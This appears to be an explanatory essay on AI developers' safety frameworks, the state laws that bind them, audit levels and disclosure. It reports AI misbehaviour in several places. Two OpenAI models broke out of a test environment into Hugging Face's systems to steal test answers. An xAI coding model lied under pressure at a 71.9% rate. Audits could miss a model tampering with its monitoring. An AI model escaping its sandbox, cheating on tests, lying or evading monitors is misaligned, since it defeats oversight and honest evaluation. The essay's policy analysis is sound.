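A developer's safety framework is a published policy on which model capabilities the company counts as dangerous and what it promises to do about them. Twelve developers have published one, most of them after a 2024 summit in Seoul where leading companies promised to do so. The company usually decides for itself whether its models have crossed the limits in its framework, and it can change those limits later.

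### Threshold, test and response

A framework combines a capability threshold, a test and a promised response. Under one unusually simple commitment, xAI ran its models on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure, and promised to deploy only those with a dishonesty rate below 50%.

Most thresholds require more judgement. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, models that reach High need safeguards before deployment, while models that reach Critical need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management decides.

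Under OpenAI's framework, a model can count as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

These policies mainly concern disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm to the clinic's patient falls far below that threshold, although OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

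### From voluntary promise to legal duty

California, New York and the European Union have all attached legal duties to these frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The law lets each company decide where to set its thresholds and how to respond when one is crossed.

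The final text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics. The Act, which is unrelated to the federal RISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act.

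| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same | Maintain a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Duty after a change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record how and why it changed, and send the update within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | None in the Code, but the AI Act allows fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
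| Who can seek it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |

New York's penalties would originally have been ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York and California also forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York's act creates no right for individuals to sue. But unlike Illinois's proposed SB 3444, neither state's law offers immunity in return for a document, and both leave a developer's other legal duties in place.

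The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be 3% of that revenue, or $600 million. However, an American prosecutor could allege several violations, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine.

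A second weakness is that these laws penalise a company for breaking its promises but hardly at all for promising little. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model whose test results are unclear, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both get the same unclear result and release their models the next day, only the first has broken the law, even though the danger is the same. Companies would therefore have good reason to prefer the second wording. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 included a stronger check that would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

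### How much companies say when they change the rules

A promise is also worth less if the company can weaken it without anyone noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and each company's own account of its changes. Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

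A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment at the same strength is not a material change.

Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is "announced" if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or its general class, but leaves out the direction or substance of the change. It is "silent" if the account identifies neither the commitment nor its general class.

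| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The company's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | The changelog states the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
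| OpenAI | Continue to enable research access for outsiders and governments | A discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of the changelog's twelve items mentions it | Silent |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates of silence come from the other eight pairs. These contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. The strict measure counts partial announcements as silent, which gives (134 + 118) / 392 = 64%. The lenient measure counts only complete silence, which gives 118 / 392 = 30%.

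Zhu then looked at whether existing commitments had become stronger or weaker. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to these commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%. Neither percentage measures the overall change in safety, because some commitments may matter much more than others, such as a promise to pause compared with a promise to hold meetings.

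On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were thus about equally likely to omit either kind of change completely, but they described weakenings more vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its rate in 2020–2024. The next version of the framework dropped the number and the dates, but the company's announcement described its definitions as sharper.

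The length of a company's account of its changes seemed to matter little. The best remedy was a redline, a copy of the document that marks every change. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0, which contained 86 material changes, 58 of them silent under the strict measure. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction, because a company can explain why it changed a framework without disclosing everything it changed.

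The study has important limits. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models also ran the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material. Their agreement with Zhu on which changes companies had announced was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because full and partial announcements are hard to tell apart.

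Re-examining the disputed cases reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore looks more stable, though it falls to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, and does not treat silence about a change as evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

### OpenAI's missing safeguards

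In several disputes, a company and its critics have interpreted the company's framework differently. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' policies and for which Gallagher writes, raised four of them.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first release that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Under OpenAI's safety framework, the safeguards for High models include protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, when the company uses the model extensively in its own work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection.

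OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's position that the safeguard applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that substitute tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed autonomy among the capabilities for which the company was still developing tests, so on OpenAI's reading, an important safeguard depended on an unfinished test.

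OpenAI at least stated its interpretation in the safety report, but the report came out with the model, so outside critics could object only after the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the original wording clear. SB 53 had taken effect in January, so California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

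The issue came up again in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. They reportedly worked by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a model now clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical level. When Nolan asked OpenAI about this, it did not answer directly. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical left room for dispute, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack might not qualify.

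In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a different model, Astra, as Critical and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

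The pause suggests that the company's safety rules can affect expensive decisions. But Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had not received that rating. OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework by early December.

### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

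The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that its own further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google referred people to tests of its predecessor.

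That inference is plausible, but Google's replies do not confirm it. A large gain on reasoning puzzles does not show that a model has become more dangerous. Under the framework, however, an increase in performance is enough to require an evaluation, and an increase of more than 50 percentage points is hard to call immaterial. If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, and the remaining complaint would be that nobody outside the company could check the results.

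SB 53 is of limited help here. It requires developers to publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" model, but it also has them describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. The attorney general could challenge Google's decision, though Google would have written much of the standard for judging it. Google issued a new version of its framework in April. By Zhu's count, the new version strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, making it one of the few revisions that strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

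### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025, xAI adopted its 50% limit on dishonesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model works by itself, as coding models often do. Zhu quotes the December 2025 version of the rule, which covers "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%, just within the limit.

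No outside body could rule on the coding model, because SB 53 had not yet taken effect and the Seoul promises were voluntary. But the precise number made the problem easy to see, since anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%. Critics found it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its less precise rule.

On 30 June 2026, xAI replaced the number with general criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation. By then SB 53 required a justification within 30 days of a material modification, so the lack of an explanation could violate the law if it covers xAI and a court considers the change material. The law does not define "material modification", and Zhu's definition would not bind a court.

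The 50% limit was probably a poor measure of safety. It would have allowed a model that lied in almost half of the tests, and nothing suggests that the danger rises sharply at that point. A better threshold would have helped, but the general criteria give outsiders nothing to compare a test result against.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic's case is different because the company openly changed its central promise. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training a model that reached certain capabilities until the required security was in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar one. The company said in its announcement that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable.

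The announcement explained the removal of the pause at length, so Zhu does not count that change as silent. But it did not mention that Anthropic had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had loosened some commitments on security audits and moved them to a different document.

That document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published on 19 December 2025 to comply with SB 53, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic would then get most of its credit for caution from the detailed policy, while the vaguer one determined what the state could penalise. To that extent, the arrangement fits the definition of an accountability shield, because it limits the company's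 legal exposure without making any model safer.

Keeping a separate legal document lets a company publish goals that it may fail to meet. This is reasonable, because the company might stop publishing ambitious policies if every promise in them could lead to a penalty. But readers need to know which promises are only goals, and few customers will compare two long policies to find out.

SB 53 left little for anyone to rule on, because it sets no minimum strength for a framework and allows a developer to weaken its own if it publishes the new version and a justification. By July, Anthropic had revised its main policy four more times, each time with a redline. It had also updated the compliance document three times and listed the changes, but Zhu could no longer find the three earlier versions on its host website, so outsiders could not check the list against them.

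### Rigid and flexible commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, says the company abandoned its fixed thresholds because they created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). For example, if tests left an even chance that a model had crossed a threshold, and crossing it would stop training for six months while competitors continued, staff would have a strong reason to decide that it had not. Under a more flexible rule, they could report the danger without automatically stopping the project. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under the pressure he describes.

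That is an advantage, because an honest warning is useful even if no fixed penalty follows. But the pressure arises both because crossing the threshold triggers an expensive automatic pause and because the company judges its own test results. Anthropic's revision addresses the expense by removing the automatic pause. Having an independent body judge the results would address the conflict of interest and keep the pause.

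Competition is a stronger argument against acting alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the public may be no safer. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard safety frameworks that became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. These arguments count against relying on voluntary promises and support a common rule, since a threshold that bound every developer would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage.

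The policy writer Dean Ball is wary of writing such thresholds into law. He thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The xAI case partly supports him. A law that copied the 50% limit in 2025 would have given official approval to a weak test, and legislators might have taken years to replace it.

A standard can be flexible and still let someone outside the company judge whether the company meets it. British companies, for example, must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a safety inspector can reject a company's reading of that rule. Gallagher compares AI with accounting in the United States, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. The experts need not be government officials, but the companies that have to meet the standards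 do not control those experts.

Lawmakers could also let companies decide what their frameworks say but make those frameworks harder to weaken. For example, they could require that a weaker commitment take effect only 90 days after it is published, while a stronger one takes effect immediately. A company could still correct a bad threshold, but it could not drop a rule in the same week that a new model violated it.

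Such a delay would not fix a framework that was weak from the start. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its compliance document to be easy to satisfy, and so expects that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

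## What audits and disclosure can and cannot show

An audit compares what a company does with a stated standard, so its value depends on that standard. If an auditor confirms that a developer followed a weak policy, the finding is accurate but gives the public little reason to feel safer. An auditor of an AI system might ask whether the company followed its own policy, whether the policy is adequate, or whether the system is safe enough in use.

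### Three questions about the clinic

Suppose the clinic promises in its policy that a nurse will approve each chatbot answer before the patient sees it. An auditor could reach three different conclusions.

| Question | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clinic follow its policy? | Checks the records of last year's 5,000 consultations | The nurse approved every answer, so the clinic passes |
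| Is the policy adequate? | Reads the policy and plants 40 wrong answers | The policy lets the nurse work from summaries, and she catches only 12 errors, so it fails |
| Is the system safe enough in use? | Runs past cases of blood clots through the whole system, including the nurse | The clinic misses about 6% of clots, not the 1% it claimed, so it fails |

The compliance check is still worth doing, because even an excellent policy protects nobody if the staff ignore it. The check would expose a clinic that skipped the review at weekends. But a patient who hears that the clinic "passed its audit" will probably assume that the auditor looked at the chatbot's advice.

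Checking safety in use takes more evidence, and it takes more to show that a system is safe than to show that it is unsafe. If the clinic's system misses 6% of clots, an auditor who tests it on 50 past clot cases has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, since 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. If it misses 1%, as the clinic claims, it has a 13% chance of getting through 200 cases without a miss, and the auditor would need about 300 clean cases to bring that chance down to 5%. The cases must also resemble what patients type, because a doctor's tidy notes about a swollen calf would make the test too easy.

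### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Its cost estimates are loose, as the paper acknowledges.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
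|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, tested from outside with its filters on and off, and some internal documents, over weeks or a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems, some of their internal workings, decision records and staff interviews, over months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, and problems outside the sample |
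| AAL-3, high | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

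Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and some of the paper's contributors work there. Other contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits.

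A higher assurance level makes an audit's answer more reliable but doesn't change the question it answers. In one of the paper's sample conclusions for AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. An AAL-4 audit of the clinic's approval records could prove beyond serious doubt that the nurse had clicked "approve" 5,000 times. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as its own policies.

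The paper also warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test a company's best-behaved model and overlook a riskier one that only its staff use, or examine a secure public website but not the servers where the company stores its models. Two components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as with the accurate summary and the diligent nurse that together led to a patient being sent home with a clot. A company can also change its filters the week after the auditor leaves, so the paper proposes certificates that lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

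The proposal covers developers and leaves out companies that only deploy other people's models, such as the clinic.

### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large AI developers to undergo outside audits. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The audit requirement has the same thresholds as California's SB 53: 10²⁶ computing operations for training and $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor every year until 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

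The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

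The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is any good. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit "relatively modest" for that reason, and says nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to promise little. California's law already gives developers the same reason.

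In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to check compliance with a section that also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to compare the developer's public claims about danger with its internal test results. But the ban covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It would not cover a claim that the clinic's chatbot gives reliable medical advice.

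Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that skips the audit, fails to follow its framework or doesn't report a serious incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights, so someone suing for negligence could try to use a published audit as evidence. A developer may instead comply with an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that such a standard would have to require equally strict audits.

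### TechNet's objection

The audit clause was the most disputed part of the bill. At an early hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then required auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts on the safety of advanced models.

This did not satisfy TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that Illinois would be making private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) adds that no certified auditors or established methods exist for this work. Another industry group, CTA,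 told the bill's sponsor that too few qualified auditors were available.

The strength of TechNet's objection about subjectivity depends on the framework being audited. An auditor could have applied xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty without any subjective judgement, but would have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's unclear rule on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could have removed much of that subjectivity by writing the rule more clearly. The objection would be much stronger against a law that asked auditors to certify models as safe, because experts do not agree on how to measure safety.

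There is a shortage of auditors, and it is unclear whether the roughly eighteen months between the law's signing and the start of the audit duty are long enough to fix it. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect their work, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. SB 315 does neither, and its reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" leaves auditors to work out what those are for AI.

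New York considered a similar duty first. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, an early version of the RAISE Act, refers to audit reports, but the final law has no audit requirement. The NYU center writes that the state initially passed the requirement, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places the removal in an earlier amendment, separate from the governor's final negotiated changes. MultiState's account is more detailed because it traces each provision through the bill's versions.

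In May, a New York senator introduced a bill to restore the duty (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require outside verifiers to identify where a framework is too vague for them to assess compliance. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. These provisions address part of TechNet's objection, but Smith Moses' tracker, *Require Outside AI Audits*, lists no progress beyond the bill's referral to a committee.

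### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's AI audit law, Local Law 144, has applied since 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for racial and sex bias at least once a year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main calculation in an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men, or 30%, and 36 of 180 women, or 20%. The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. American officials have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that published the 0.67 and kept using the tool would comply with this law, though it might break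 others.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how the law was working by having 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, so an employer can decide that its tool does not count. An outsider cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which might mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

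In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of the New York City department responsible for the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

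Illinois avoids part of this problem because companies can't redefine their revenue and use of computing power as easily as employers can redefine their use of a hiring tool. The state also has to watch only a handful of developers. But its attorney general will still need staff to read and question the audits.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

Audits can also disappoint when every company complies, as Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot easily inspect things like the quality of teaching or medical care, so they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling them. The organisation then builds systems that are easy to audit, with forms, targets and records, and the audit confirms that these exist. This reassures people even though nobody has examined the teaching or care itself. If a scandal follows, people usually demand more audits.

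An audit under the Illinois requirement to assess internal controls could confirm that the controls exist without showing whether they affect decisions. A developer might appoint a chief safety officer, write a procedure for raising concerns and keep minutes of every meeting. An auditor can check all of this, yet the officer might never delay a release. To find that out, the auditor would have to ask what happened the last time the officer objected to one.

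Power's criticism does not apply to all auditing. For example, planting wrong answers among the chatbot's real ones is an audit procedure whose results can embarrass the clinic.

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use "audit-washing" to describe audits that give false assurance that a company is complying with laws and norms, and so provide cover for harmful practices. They propose specifying who conducts an audit, why, what it covers, and what standard it uses. If the clinic advertised its approval records as an "independent safety audit", it would be audit-washing even if every number in the report were correct. If a court or regulator then treated the clinic more leniently, the audit would also shield it from accountability.

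### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Suppose an audit firm earns $300,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If a critical report would end the contract, issuing one would cost the firm $3 million in profit. If a false clean report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the firm has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $30 million. Professional pride and fear of prosecution also encourage honesty, but the financial pressure favors a false clean report.

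SB 315 addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest by barring the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barring payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so the $3 million remains at stake. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want limits on how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, public registers of conflicts, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. They also say that lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit and that, at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit.

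A field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than of the risk that an AI model will help someone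 build a weapon.

### Disclosures that outsiders can test

Disclosure raises the same three questions as auditing, since a company can publish a lot about its policies without showing how its product performs. The value of a disclosure depends on whether a reader could use it to discover that the company was wrong.

| Subject | A claim that an outsider could test | A claim that an outsider could not test |
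|---|---|---|
| Methods | "We ran these 300 cases through the version released in March" | "We test our chatbot rigorously" |
| Results | "The nurse caught 12 of 40 planted errors" | "Expert review keeps our patients safe" |
| Incidents | "In 5,000 consultations, we sent home two patients with blood clots" | "We learn from every incident" |
| Changes | "On 3 May we raised the nurse's limit from 20 reviews an hour to 30" | "We have streamlined our review process" |

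Testing the claims in the middle column still requires some access. An outsider can repeat the 300 cases only if the March version is still available, and can check the number of missed clots only with the clinic's records or help from local hospitals. Precise claims can also mislead when they are selected, since a developer might run twenty tests and publish the best three. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the evaluator records the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results.

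Changes belong in the table because an accurate disclosure can go out of date. Companies often leave changes to their safety frameworks out of their summaries, so readers still have to compare the versions that SB 53 requires large developers to publish.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document their work starting before training begins. A developer would write down the abilities it expects a model to have and the risks it foresees, then record its tests, any unexpected behaviour during training, and its reasons for accepting particular risks. If the model turned out to have an unexpected ability, the developer would pause and assess it. An outsider could later compare the developer's predictions with what happened, which a report written at release does not allow.

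Kierans and colleagues ask for evidence that a company confronted its difficulties as well as completing its forms, and they draw their reasons from other industries. Aviation software standards require traceable documentation through the whole life of a program, which lets authorities audit it. In healthcare, patients struggle to show whether a doctor's mistake or a faulty AI system caused an injury, because the evidence often lies in how the developer built and tested the system. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

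The paper also argues that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal risk, since courts may use voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to decide what reasonable care requires. That is plausible for a company that acts on the problems it finds, but if a company ignores them, the same records could become a plaintiff's strongest evidence, as Ford's crash tests did. The paper goes too far when it suggests that many AI companies are already breaching a duty of care because they appear to have no plan for halting a dangerous project. The framework is voluntary and adaptable, so a court would probably treat departing from it as only one piece of evidence of a breach.

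The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores how much developers disclose. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gives an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some of the criteria and added new companies, so part of the drop may not reflect greater secrecy by the companies they had scored before. Developers were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. An outsider would most need the information about use and effects to judge whether a model is safe in use. A high score means that a company has published a lot of information, not that the information is accurate or the product is safe.

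### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Illinois will require developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports. Illinois will also let members of the public report incidents.

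The Illinois definition leaves out most of what goes wrong. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no one was reported hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The clinic's missed blood clot would not count. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation and other dangerous industries that near misses matter, because they often give the first warning of a serious accident.

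The reports are also confidential. From 2029, the state will publish an annual summary without company names, which may help researchers see patterns but will not help a customer choose between two developers.

Employees can reveal what audits and official reports miss. An auditor at AAL-1 largely trusts the company's statements, while an engineer inside the company may know that the team rewrote a test after the model failed it. But employees can lose a lot by speaking out. Vox reported in 2024 that departing OpenAI staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped this condition.

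SB 315 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. If the complaint concerns a director, the company does not have to share it with that director.

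These new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another team who found an alarming result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York removed similar protections from its bill. MultiState reports that the office of its sponsor, Alex Bores, believed existing labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

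### Secrecy, security and small firms

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as training methods that cost millions of dollars to develop and the weaknesses of their filters. Illinois lets developers redact what they publish but requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

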